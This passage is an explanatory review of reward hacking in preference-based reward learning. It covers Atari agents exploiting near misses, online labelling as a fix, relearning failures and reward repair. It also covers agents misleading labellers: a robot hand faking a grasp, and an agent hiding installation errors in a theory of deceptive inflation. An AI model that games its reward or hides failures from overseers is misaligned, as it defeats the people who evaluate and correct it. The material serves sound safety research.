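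They also distinguish between two ways of getting an undeserved reward. An agent can find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, which they call reward gaming, or it can interfere with the process that produces the reward, for example by changing the reward model's code, which they call reward tampering. The Atari agents could not alter the reward model, so their high rewards came entirely from gaming.

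### Near misses

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the three agents. The captions survive in *Specification Gaming Examples*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of programs that satisfy the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designers intended. In Hero, the reward model gave credit for actions that looked as if they would shoot a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave credit too early for a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key, which the agent never grabbed. In Private Eye, it gave credit for actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not. The captions don't show how often the agents did these things or whether they account for the whole drop in score.

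All three behaviours are near misses, which fits the researchers' view that the agents exploited imprecisely timed rewards. An agent that plays well and jumps towards the key usually gets it a moment later, so the jump and the points tend to fall in the same clip. A reward model that rewards the jump therefore predicts the labels almost as well as one that rewards getting the key.

Clips that start or end between the early credit and the points provide a little evidence against the early credit. Suppose the reward model gives credit five steps, or a third of a second, before the points arrive. A 25-step clip that includes at least one of the two moments has 30 possible starting points. From 20 of them, the clip includes both moments, so the timing error doesn't affect its total. From five, the clip ends after the credit but before the points, so the model overrates it. From the other five,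 it starts after the credit but still includes the points, so the model underrates it. Only a third of the relevant clips can therefore reveal the error, and Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have few relevant clips because points are so rare.

The design of the reward model probably made precise timing harder. At each step, it had to predict the reward that was about to arrive from the last four frames, without information about the action the agent was taking. A shot that is about to hit and one that is about to miss can look almost the same at that moment. The image was also coarse. The original Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and the reward model's input was 84, so a miss by two pixels became a miss by one, and the researchers added random noise to the input to prevent overfitting. (They had tried giving the model the agent's actions as well, but it didn't improve performance.)

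Ibarz and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting by adding a penalty proportional to the square of each predicted reward, which may have encouraged the model to spread its credit over time. If a clip's rewards should total 1, the model can predict 1 at a single step, which gives a sum of squares of 1, or 0.2 at each of five steps, which gives a sum of only 0.2. The preference labels often can't distinguish between the two, so the penalty favours the spread-out version. How much this mattered depends on the strength of the penalty, which the paper doesn't give.

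A small timing error makes no difference if the agent goes on to complete the task. It becomes a problem in these games because the agent can repeat a near miss but not a success. An agent that narrowly misses the key can try again, but once it takes the key, the key is gone and the next points may be far away.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.4 for approaching the key and 0.6 for taking it. An agent that takes the key earns 1, once. An agent that approaches the key and retreats every 25 steps earns 0.4 each time, or 16 over 1,000 steps, without ever scoring a point. The agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, which makes the endless approaches worth about 1.8, still well above the 1 for taking the key. Taking the key would be worthwhile only if the agent had other points within easy reach.

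The error probably stayed hidden in the original run because a successful agent takes the key every time it gets close. Until a policy approached the key without taking it, the oracle had no such behaviour to label.

Leike and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs could be another source of such errors. These are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to misread them. For example, a network might classify a picture of a cat as a dog after someone alters a few pixels. An agent can't edit the screen directly, so it would have to produce such images by playing. The near misses were more ordinary, because the agent exploited a resemblance between almost succeeding and succeeding that a person would also recognise.

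Similar failures occurred with other kinds of learned reward. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2019 case in which a robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a network trained to distinguish pictures of the finished task from other pictures. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had no failures that looked like this.

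### An incomplete reward or a loophole

In both the rallies in Pong and the near misses in Hero, a policy exploited a reward model that received no new labels. In the algebra above, both are errors in situations that the policy came to visit more often. But the reward models were deficient in different ways, which affects what could have prevented each failure.

The Pong model correctly treated losing points as bad, but it was incomplete. An agent that maximises an incomplete reward can improve for a long time and then stop, as the Pong agent did. The gap would have been fairly easy to predict from the labelled clips, because the agent hardly ever scored in them. A more varied set of clips, even one collected entirely in advance, might well have fixed the problem.

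The frozen models from 2018 had no obvious gap of this kind. Each had already been used to train an agent to play about as well as the method allowed. But they overrated specific behaviours that were close to good play. Looking through the labelled clips would probably not have revealed these flaws, because a clip of an agent repeatedly just missing a spider is unlikely to exist until an agent has learned to do it. A larger set of labels collected in advance might have missed them too, whereas online labelling can catch such behaviour once the agent begins to rely on it.

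The results for Pong fit this distinction. Ibarz and colleagues do not list Pong among the games in which a frozen reward model led to a collapse, and by the end of a full run their reward model for Pong had plenty of examples of the agent scoring. With online labelling, their agents won by an average of 19 points. These results support the distinction only weakly, because the 2018 agents also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the 2017 agents.

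The boundary isn't sharp. The Hero model was arguably incomplete too, since it hadn't fully learned that a missed shot is worth nothing. The cases differ mostly in whether someone could have found the gap by examining the labels.

The 2018 experiment also does not show how much of the damage came from freezing the reward model, because the researchers replaced the agent at the same time. The oracle had labelled the first agent's behaviour, so the reward model was most reliable for what that agent did as it learned. A new agent starts from different random weights and may behave differently during training, a problem that later researchers studied as relearning failure. Separating the two effects would also require letting the original agent continue training with its reward model frozen, and Ibarz and colleagues do not report such a run.

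## Why did continued labelling help, and where did it fail?

With online labelling, behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips sent to the labeller. Ibarz and colleagues argued that labellers can therefore close a loophole as soon as exploiting it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour.

In the earlier example from Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward is 0.4 for approaching the key and 0.6 for taking it. As training continues, the agent more often approaches the key repeatedly without taking it, so randomly chosen clips begin to show this behaviour. The oracle compares one of these clips with a clip of the agent wandering around an empty room. The agent scores no points in either clip, so the oracle labels them a tie, but the reward model had predicted a 60% chance that the approach would win. When the researchers refit the model, its prediction moves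 closer to the 50% that a tie implies. After enough labels like this, approaching the key earns almost nothing by itself, and the agent moves on to other behaviour.

The correction here comes mostly from ties. A label pushes down a clip's total reward with a force equal to the predicted probability that the clip wins, minus the label. For the tie between the near miss and an empty room, this is 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10. The force is larger when the near miss is compared with a clip in which the agent takes the key (0.35 − 0, or 0.35), but the model can also fit that label by raising the reward for taking the key. The tie with the empty room trains the model to give the near miss the same reward as doing nothing.

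In the 2018 system, a correction also changed what the agent learned from earlier steps. The agent trained on a memory of up to a million of these steps, stored without their rewards. Each time the agent reused a step, the current reward model scored it again, so old near misses lost their reward along with new ones.

### How quickly labels could catch a loophole

Both teams collected labels at a declining rate, which Christiano and colleagues call "label annealing". On Atari, the rate after *T* steps was roughly proportional to

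$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

Ibarz and colleagues divided each run of 50 million steps into 500 rounds, each lasting 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. They kept the reward model fixed during a round, then added new labels and refitted it. The labelling rate halved by 5 million steps and fell to one eleventh of its initial value by the end of the run. Their 6,300 later labels, spread over this schedule, work out at about 53 after the first round and 5 after the last.

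The share of useful labels is smaller still. Both clips in a pair came from the latest round, and a pair gives little information about a loophole unless exactly one clip shows it. Two clips of the same near miss get a tie, which the reward model already predicts. If a share *p* of clips shows the loophole, the share of useful pairs is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of clips that show the loophole | Useful pairs per round at the start | Useful pairs per round at the end |
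| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 26 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.5 |

So a rare loophole is hard to catch, as one would expect, but so is one that has taken over almost completely. (Choosing pairs more cleverly might help. Ibarz and colleagues tried the 2017 method of picking pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, but it did no better than random choice and slowed down the refits, so they dropped the ensemble altogether.)

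These figures suggest that the agent can exploit an error for several rounds before new labels correct it. Human labelling added a further delay because labels arrived only about every six hours, and the agent played about 22 hours of game time between batches.

The two teams also treated old labels differently. Ibarz and colleagues kept them all. Christiano and colleagues used only the latest 3,000, so the 500 labels on random play dropped out within the first third of a run. Their reward model trained continuously, going through all 3,000 labels about every 30,000 steps the agent took. Dropping old labels could in principle reopen a loophole that those labels had closed, but neither team compared the two approaches.

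Ibarz and colleagues liken the repair cycle to adversarial training, in which researchers make a classifier harder to fool by training it on correctly labelled adversarial inputs. In both cases, an optimiser searches for errors and the errors become training data. But a program attacking an image classifier can quickly calculate a misleading image from the classifier's weights, and the correct label is already available because slightly altering a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. An Atari agent has to come across each error by playing, and someone has to judge the result. The search also covers only what one agent happens to try, so another agent might reach errors that the first never did.

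### The claim that exploitation lasted only with frozen labels

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped collecting labels, and concluded that online labelling was effective in preventing it in Atari games. During online training, the score still fell temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. These drops would be expected if the agent exploits an error in the learned reward until new labels correct it. Noise probably made them worse because a mistaken label in favour of a near miss strengthens the loophole, and late in a run there may be only one or two other labels to counter it.

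The claim is based on runs of 50 million steps in nine games. The researchers don't say how many temporary drops there were or how long they lasted, and a run could end during one.

Online labels also did harm in Private Eye, where agents that learned from expert recordings and preference labels did worse than agents that only imitated the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues call the labels "seriously damaging" in this game. They solved the problem by automatically pairing each clip of the agent's initial play with a random clip from the recordings and labelling the recorded clip as better. Agents trained with these 1,000 extra labels reached the 52,000 points reported earlier. The researchers don't report the learned reward for the failed runs, so it is unclear whether those runs involved exploitation.

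### New agents on rewards learned online

The frozen-model experiment took up only half a page of the 2018 paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model alongside one agent with online labels, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from random weights. A relearning failure occurs when, under the true reward, the original agent does well but the new ones do badly.

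One set of experiments used Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. Each reward model got 2,000 labels on pairs of 50-step clips, with 40 labels in each of 50 rounds. The labels came from a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes mislabelled close pairs. The researchers varied the original agent's training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of labels fixed. The agent therefore took between 20,000 and 160,000 steps per round, a range that includes the 100,000 used by Ibarz and colleagues. For each training length, the researchers trained ten reward models and five new agents on each.

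When the original agents trained for longer, they ran better, but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of labelled clips was responsible. An agent that trains for longer between rounds becomes good after fewer rounds, so most of its clips show good running. In an eight-million-step run they examined, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a one-million-step run covered the whole range. A reward model trained mostly on good running may distinguish well between fast and slightly faster running but give poor guidance to a beginner that still falls over. The researchers did not test this hypothesis, for example by adding more clips of bad running.

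This failure may not be reward model exploitation. The published curves show only the true reward, so the new agents may have earned high learned rewards for bad running, or they may have failed to learn. The labelling rate was constant. A declining rate, or the 2017 practice of taking a quarter of the robot labels from an untrained policy, would have put more examples of bad running into the data and might have reduced the problem.

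A second experiment shows exploitation more clearly. The agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into an inside and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. It earns reward by staying inside. Each reward model got 2,500 labels. McKinney and colleagues then calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward model directly, so poor policy training can't explain a bad result. With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards close to zero.

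The original agents had spent most of their time inside, so few labels covered the outside, and the networks gave some outside cells very high rewards for no reason. The researchers call these "reward delusions". The original agent could do well if it avoided them, but the new policy was optimal for the whole grid and went straight to the highest reward, wherever it was.

When McKinney and colleagues averaged an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The ensemble hardly changed how the original agents performed, so testing only those agents would have missed its benefit. If five networks make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of the error of one. A false peak is then much less likely to exceed the real reward for staying inside.

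Ibarz and colleagues used single networks as their frozen reward models, so an ensemble might have helped there too. But networks trained on the same labels would probably all overrate a near miss, because it closely resembles behaviour that the labels do cover.

Longer training did not always cause relearning failures. In a smaller grid, where the agent had to reach one corner, new policies did slightly better than the original agents and did not get significantly worse as the original agents trained for longer. The learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, according to a standard measure of the difference between reward functions, but this did not visibly harm the new policies. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a simple world either finds the best policy or fails completely, so gradual decline is unlikely. They also caution that the Atari failures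 may have a different cause from the failures they found.

### Fifty rounds of new labels

Online labelling can fail to protect even the agent being trained, which relearning failures alone do not show. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found one such case in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which studied simulated robot tasks such as feeding a patient with a spoon. In most of their experiments, they collected all the labels before policy training began, but in one they added labels during training.

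They began with a reward model fitted to an existing set of labelled runs and trained a policy on it. In each round, they took ten runs of the latest policy and labelled every pair of new runs and every pair of a new run with an old one. They added these labels to the data and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences in the test data very accurately, but the policy still performed badly by the true reward.

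A lack of labels can't be the explanation. Each round's ten new runs make 45 pairs among themselves and at least 400 more with old runs, since the smallest of the paper's data sets contained 40 old runs. That is at least 22,000 new labels over 50 rounds, more than three times as many as Ibarz and colleagues used in a whole run. Drawing both clips from the same policy can't be the problem either, because most of the pairs compared the latest policy with older behaviour.

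Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not explain the result, but their setup differed from the Atari one in several ways. Each label compared two whole runs instead of two short clips, so training had to identify which of many moments made a run bad. The reward model also started out fitting a large set of labels well for the wrong reasons. If several measurements correlate with success in the data, new labels that rule out one may just make the model rely on another. There were also 50 rounds of correction, compared with 500 on Atari.

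The use of robots is unlikely to be the main difference. For Reacher, a task in which an arm has to touch a target, 700 labels on short clips collected during training worked well in 2017. Tien and colleagues' reward models failed on the same task with more than 52,000 labels collected in advance. The form and timing of the labels seem to have mattered more than the type of task, although nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

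### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested several methods on four tasks: watering tomatoes in a grid, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic. A version of the 2017 method, with an ensemble and new labels in every round, often got worse with more labels before improving again.

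In the tomato task, the agent earns true reward only the first time it visits a tomato. After about 1,800 labels, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which the preferred run had more tomato visits, and it had learned to reward the agent for being in a cell with a tomato. The agent then stayed at a single tomato. Later labels could correct this, but small changes in the learned reward led to large changes in behaviour. The researchers point out that such a method is hard to use without a true reward, because nobody can tell which round to stop after.

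Preference-Based Reward Repair starts from a hand-written reward formula and learns a correction to it. The formulas tested all had serious flaws. The traffic formula rewarded high average speed, so the self-driving cars learned to block the slip road and keep other cars off the motorway. The tomato formula gave credit for watering tomatoes, but also for standing at a sprinkler that made them all look watered.

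*Residual Reward Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed learning such a correction, with good results on robots. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the method to the tomato task, it got stuck. The agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. All the labelled runs came from this agent, and the labels favoured runs that visited more of those three tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward along that route. The agent never went to the other half of the grid, so the labels gave the reward model no information about what was there.

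Preference-Based Reward Repair instead compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few human demonstrations. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward, pair its runs with the reference policy's, collect labels (361 per round for the tomato task and 6,241 for the pandemic task) and refit the correction to the reward. If the agent is exploiting a loophole, the reference policy's runs provide a contrast that pairs of the agent's own runs lack. When the researchers replaced half of the pairs with pairs of the agent's own runs, learning became less efficient and less stable, although this version eventually did better in the pandemic task.

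The update rule matters too. Suppose the formula gives 10 to a run that ends at the sprinkler and 3 to a run of the reference policy, but the label prefers the reference policy. The ordinary loss can fit this label by lowering the first total or by raising the second. Raising it teaches the agent to copy the reference policy, which may be mediocre. Let *G* be the total correction to a run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise

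$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left(G_1^2 + G_2^2\right) + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\left(G_{\text{preferred}}^2\right)$$

The first mean penalises any change to pairs that the hand-written formula already ranked correctly. The second covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and penalises only changes to the run that won. In the example, raising the reference run by 8 adds 64 to its squared correction, while lowering the sprinkler run by 8 adds nothing to either penalty. The repair with the smallest penalty is therefore to lower the reward for the loophole, and the agent then tries whatever the formula ranks next. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough labels can still override the formula.

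After each round of labelling, the method did at least as well as the alternatives on all four tasks. The version of the 2017 method matched it on the traffic task. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well as a trained one, so the contrast it provides seems to matter more than its quality. However, with a random reward formula, the method did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task.

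Reward repair can also stop too early. Once the agent beats the reference policy, the labels may agree with the existing formula, so there is no reason to change it, even if a better policy exists. The researchers prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but this does not rule out a better one. The proof assumes error-free labels on every possible pair of runs, far more than any experiment could supply.

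All these methods need labels that rate behaviour exploiting the loophole lower than behaviour that doesn't. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preference labels to repair a learned simulator instead of a reward model, illustrates how labels can favour the exploit instead. An agent plans two routes to a goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes only three because the flawed simulator lets the agent pass through a wall. A person asked which route is better at the task may well choose the impossible one, but may choose the seven-step route if asked which is more realistic.

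### Steering one agent or capturing the task

McKinney and colleagues point out that relearning failures may not matter to someone who only needs a policy for the training environment, since that person can keep the policy and discard the reward model. But they argue that a method with these failures has used the reward model to help learn a policy, and should not count as learning a reward function.

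It is easier for a reward model to guide training than to define the task. To guide training, it only has to favour improvements on what the agent is doing now, and it can become wrong about behaviour the agent has left behind. For example, a Pong reward model could stop judging a beginner's mistakes correctly once the agent no longer makes them, and training on only the latest labels makes this more likely. Online labelling keeps the reward model roughly accurate near the current policy. The Atari results are good evidence that this can be enough to train one agent, but they don't show that the finished reward model describes the game.

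The difference matters when someone reuses the reward model, perhaps with a stronger training algorithm or a larger policy network. It also matters for methods without a trained policy. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), sampling-based control, which tries many possible action sequences and picks one that scores well, also exploits rewards learned from human preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether their repaired rewards could be reused in this way. They trained new policies with different random seeds on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, and all three rewards led to near-optimal performance. Their procedure may have helped, because it trains a new policy in every round, whereas Ibarz and colleagues, like McKinney and colleagues, kept training a single agent. A reward that works only for an agent with a particular history would tend to fail during the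 repair, when labels can still correct it. On these three tasks, though, each policy trained during the repair started from the reference policy's weights, which is easier than starting from random weights.

The researchers then let the new policies train for longer than any policy had during the repair. Performance held up on traffic and improved on the pandemic task, but on the insulin task it eventually deteriorated. They recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. The insulin reward is therefore reusable only up to a certain amount of optimisation, and it would be hard to notice when a policy had passed that point without access to the true reward.

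## How did agents come to fool or mislead human labellers?

Most of the failures described so far occurred with a synthetic oracle, which can't misjudge a clip the way a person can. If labellers consistently prefer some kind of bad behaviour, the reward model may fit their labels perfectly and still train the agent to do the wrong thing.

### The hand in front of the ball

The best-known example is a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. OpenAI reported in a 2017 post that the robot instead held its hand in front of the ball, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The team then added thick white lines to make depth easier to judge, and says this addressed the problem.

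The post doesn't give the number of labels, how often the robot faked a grasp, or whether it learned to grasp properly after the lines were added. It also has no controlled comparison of runs with and without the lines. Grasping isn't among the eight robotics tasks in the paper by Christiano and colleagues, so there are no learning curves for it. The case is good evidence that labellers can be fooled in this way, but not of how often it happens.

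Online labelling would not have stopped the hand from hovering in front of the ball, because new clips of the hovering look like successes and labellers prefer them to clips of an idle hand. Refitting the reward model to these labels keeps the reward for hovering high. Online labelling could correct the near misses in Montezuma's Revenge because the oracle's labels were based on whether the agent had actually taken the key.

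A robot can learn to fake a grasp even if the illusion fools the labeller only some of the time. Suppose a labeller prefers a fake grasp to an idle hand in 80% of comparisons, and a real grasp to an idle hand in 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in total reward is the logarithm of the odds. If an idle hand gets a reward of 0, a fake grasp gets log 4, or 1.39, and a real one gets log 19, or 2.94. A real grasp therefore gets the most reward, but a beginner can't grasp reliably. If a failed attempt gets nothing, faking gives more reward on average until the robot succeeds in about 47% of its attempts. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

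The other safeguards in the 2017 method don't help much. The correction for random answers assumes that a labeller is equally likely to make a mistake on any pair. Choosing pairs on which the three networks disagree will tend to leave out pairs that show the illusion, because all three have learned the same preference.

Even a reward model with better information than the labeller could make the same mistake. For the robots in the paper, the network's input was a list of measurements from the simulator rather than a video. A network could use similar measurements to detect that the hand isn't touching the ball, but training wouldn't teach it to do so if the labels treat a fake grasp as a real one.

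The process that produces such policies requires no intent, and the policy needs no information about the camera or the person watching, although OpenAI's description of these policies as ones that "trick the evaluators" sounds deliberate. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random and sometimes passes between the camera and the ball. Labellers prefer clips in which this happens, so the reward model scores them higher, and the training algorithm makes the movements that led there more likely.

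### Good intentions in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

A labeller can also see a clip well and still teach the agent something unhelpful. In the 2018 experiments with human labels, this happened in the three games where people did clearly worse than the oracle.

In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Ibarz and colleagues found that this sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. The labellers' priority is understandable, because a 1.7-second clip of Pong often shows a hit but no point, which leaves them little else to judge by. In Breakout, the written instructions may have contributed, since the 2017 version lists hitting the ball first, before breaking the blocks. For Pong, that version mentions only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and not letting it past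 one's own.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers punished deaths, which do not reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. Suppose the labels penalize a death as much as they reward getting the key, and the agent dies in three out of four attempts to reach it. Each attempt then has an average value of 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5 keys, so standing still is better. Under the game's scoring, each attempt is worth +0.25 keys, at least until the agent runs out of lives.

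The labellers may not have come up with this penalty themselves. The 2017 Atari instructions include the advice that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad". Montezuma's Revenge wasn't one of the 2017 games, but Ibarz and colleagues say they gave their contractors the same instruction to judge only the visible outcome. If they reused the rest of the text, the contractors were following a rule that works well in Space Invaders but badly in a game that requires risky exploration.

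In this game, which awards few points, the labellers also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere in particular. But this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. They note that MacGlashan and colleagues had argued in 2017 that people are bad at shaping rewards.

Suppose labels in favour of exploration teach the reward model to give 0.2 for walking towards a door and 0 for walking back. An agent can then pace back and forth indefinitely, earning 0.2 per lap. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this: the bonus for moving towards a goal has to be matched by an equal penalty for moving away, apart from an adjustment for discounting. Pacing then earns nothing, and the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. But a labeller who compares two short clips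 doesn't check whether the rewards cancel out over a full lap. Walking back from the door may look like exploration too, in which case both halves of the lap earn a reward.

This resembles the near misses that agents exploited with frozen reward models, except that here the labels themselves give credit for the unhelpful behaviour. In the near misses, the reward model gave credit at the wrong moment, and correct labels could fix that.

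Human shaping worked for the four-legged Ant and in Enduro. The Ant instructions may have helped by favouring the faster of two upright robots, so that one that walked would beat one that stood still. In Enduro, an agent that keeps getting closer to the next car eventually passes it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the habit that labellers encouraged apparently had no such link to the actual goal.

All of these runs used online labelling, so the labellers had many chances to see the agent dropping balls or standing around. They could have changed their minds, but their labels might well have stayed the same, because a clip of the agent standing still beats one of it dying, and two clips of it standing still are a tie. Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as a mismatch between the labeller's goal and the game's, not as reward hacking, so the cases don't contradict their claim that hacking persisted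 only with frozen labels. But they make that claim less reassuring for anyone using human labellers instead of an oracle. The evidence is thin, though, since each human-label experiment was run only once.

### What a short clip hides

Christiano and colleagues instructed labellers to judge only the clip in front of them and to ignore even whether the agent had more lives left or had reached a later level.

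This rule of judging only visible events keeps the labels closer to the reward model's assumption that a preference depends on the sum of the rewards within each clip. If a labeller prefers a clip because the agent is on level three, the reward model can fit that preference only by assigning more reward to something the agent did during those 1.7 seconds, or to being on level three.

But the rule also hides the causes of what a clip shows. If the agent drops the ball on purpose and gets an easy hit two seconds later, no clip can contain both events. A clip that starts after the drop shows only a successful hit, and a labeller who follows the instructions is right to reward it. Similarly, the instructions say to treat a clip that starts just after the agent has died as average play.

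Short clips can also leave out the consequences of an agent's behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine that keeps shooting fish while its air runs low looks better in a 1.7-second clip than one that heads for the surface and shoots nothing. Labellers were told that running out of air is very bad, but a labeller who follows the instructions strictly can mark down only the clip in which it happens. The reward model then has to learn the penalty from a few such clips, and the training algorithm has to trace it back to the decision to stay down.

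The preference for exploration suggests that labellers did not follow the rule strictly. An agent that is only heading somewhere has not achieved anything yet, so labellers who preferred that clip were judging what would happen next. Some labels were apparently based on what happened in the clip and others on what the labeller expected to follow, and the reward model could not distinguish the two.

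Longer clips would have shown more context but taken longer to judge. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips were more informative overall but less informative per frame. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length. This criterion makes good use of a labeller's time, but it doesn't account for how far apart causes and effects are in a given game.

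In Q\*bert, the 2017 agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues report that the same method reached about 13,000 points with 5,500 labels from the oracle. Contractors could answer "can't tell" but were asked to keep this to a minimum unless they were truly confused, so some of their labels were probably guesses.

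Clip length can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 clips were just as long, and agents trained on human labels did about as well in Q\*bert as those trained on the oracle's. The 2018 agents also learned from an expert's recordings, which may have made up for poor labels or produced play that was easier to judge.

### A theory of judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a person labels behaviour that they can see only in part. Their labeller wants the right thing and knows that some of the picture is missing. On seeing an observation, such as a video from one camera, the labeller considers what might really have happened, gives each possibility a probability, and judges by the average. If *G*(*s*) is the true total reward of a run *s*, *O*(*s*) is what the labeller sees of it, and *B* is the labeller's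 belief, the run appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Ordinary training assumes that the labeller saw everything, so with unlimited labels it learns *G*obs, up to a constant, instead of *G*. The agent then maximises how good its behaviour appears to the labeller.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. For any policy, averaging over its runs gives

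$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If the policy with the highest apparent value does not have the highest true value, and the policy with the highest true value does not have the highest apparent value, then the first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first policy. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

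Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy is overestimated more and appears more valuable than the truly best policy. The hand in front of the ball fits this description. They call it overjustification when a policy is underestimated less than the best policy but has a lower true value, because it spends effort on making a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who has a one-hour weekly meeting with a supervisor. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour going through the work in detail, which keeps the supervisor better informed but wastes most of the hour.

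Their definition of deception requires that false beliefs serve some end other than the truth, but not that the deceiver intends to create them. Other researchers' definitions do require intent, and the robot hand would probably not count as deceptive under those.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide error messages during the installation, in which case a failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. The labeller sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −5.

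Suppose the installation works half the time, and the labeller considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely. The labeller then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and a visible failure at its true value of −4.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
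| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors because the labeller would prefer a visible failure to a silent log only if they were more than 83% sure that the silent log concealed a failure.

Making the labeller more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, however. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the labeller is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the driver is the best choice, with a true value of 1, but it now appears to the labeller to be worth −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on labels from a simulated person, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

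A labeller who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. They could work out how often silence meant failure, so the apparent value would equal the true value on average. The researchers consider such a labeller unrealistic, but the result suggests that experience with an agent could help. A labeller who has once caught the robot faking a grasp may be more careful with the next clip. An instruction to judge each clip only by what it shows discourages this kind of learning.

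The theory explains the robot hand better than it explains the Atari labellers. A labeller who penalises a death in Montezuma's Revenge has seen the death correctly but values it differently from the game's scoring, so better information about the clip would not remove the disagreement.

### Correcting for what the labeller believed

If the problem comes from treating a partial view as a full one, training could account for the labeller's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. If the researchers know that a labeller mistook the clip for a real grasp, they can attribute the good label to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position. The mistaken label then becomes useful evidence that the person wants the ball grasped.

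Lang and colleagues tested a version of this in four small simulated cases, including the two above. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training with a correct model of the labeller's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the first described above, the agent still hid its errors.

It failed because the labels lacked some information entirely. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the labeller considers them equally likely and the average is 11, the true values could both be 11, but 1 for leaving the messages on and 21 for switching them off would fit the labels equally well. More labels can't show which pair is correct, and a learner that picks the second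 pair will hide errors. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for this remaining freedom in choosing values that fit the labels. They also construct a case in which some of the rewards that fit the labels lead to worse policies than ordinary training does.

When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the model of the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. But the model is hard to get, because it must give a probability for every sequence of states that could lie behind every possible observation. These probabilities differ from person to person, and people don't actually think about whole sequences of states.

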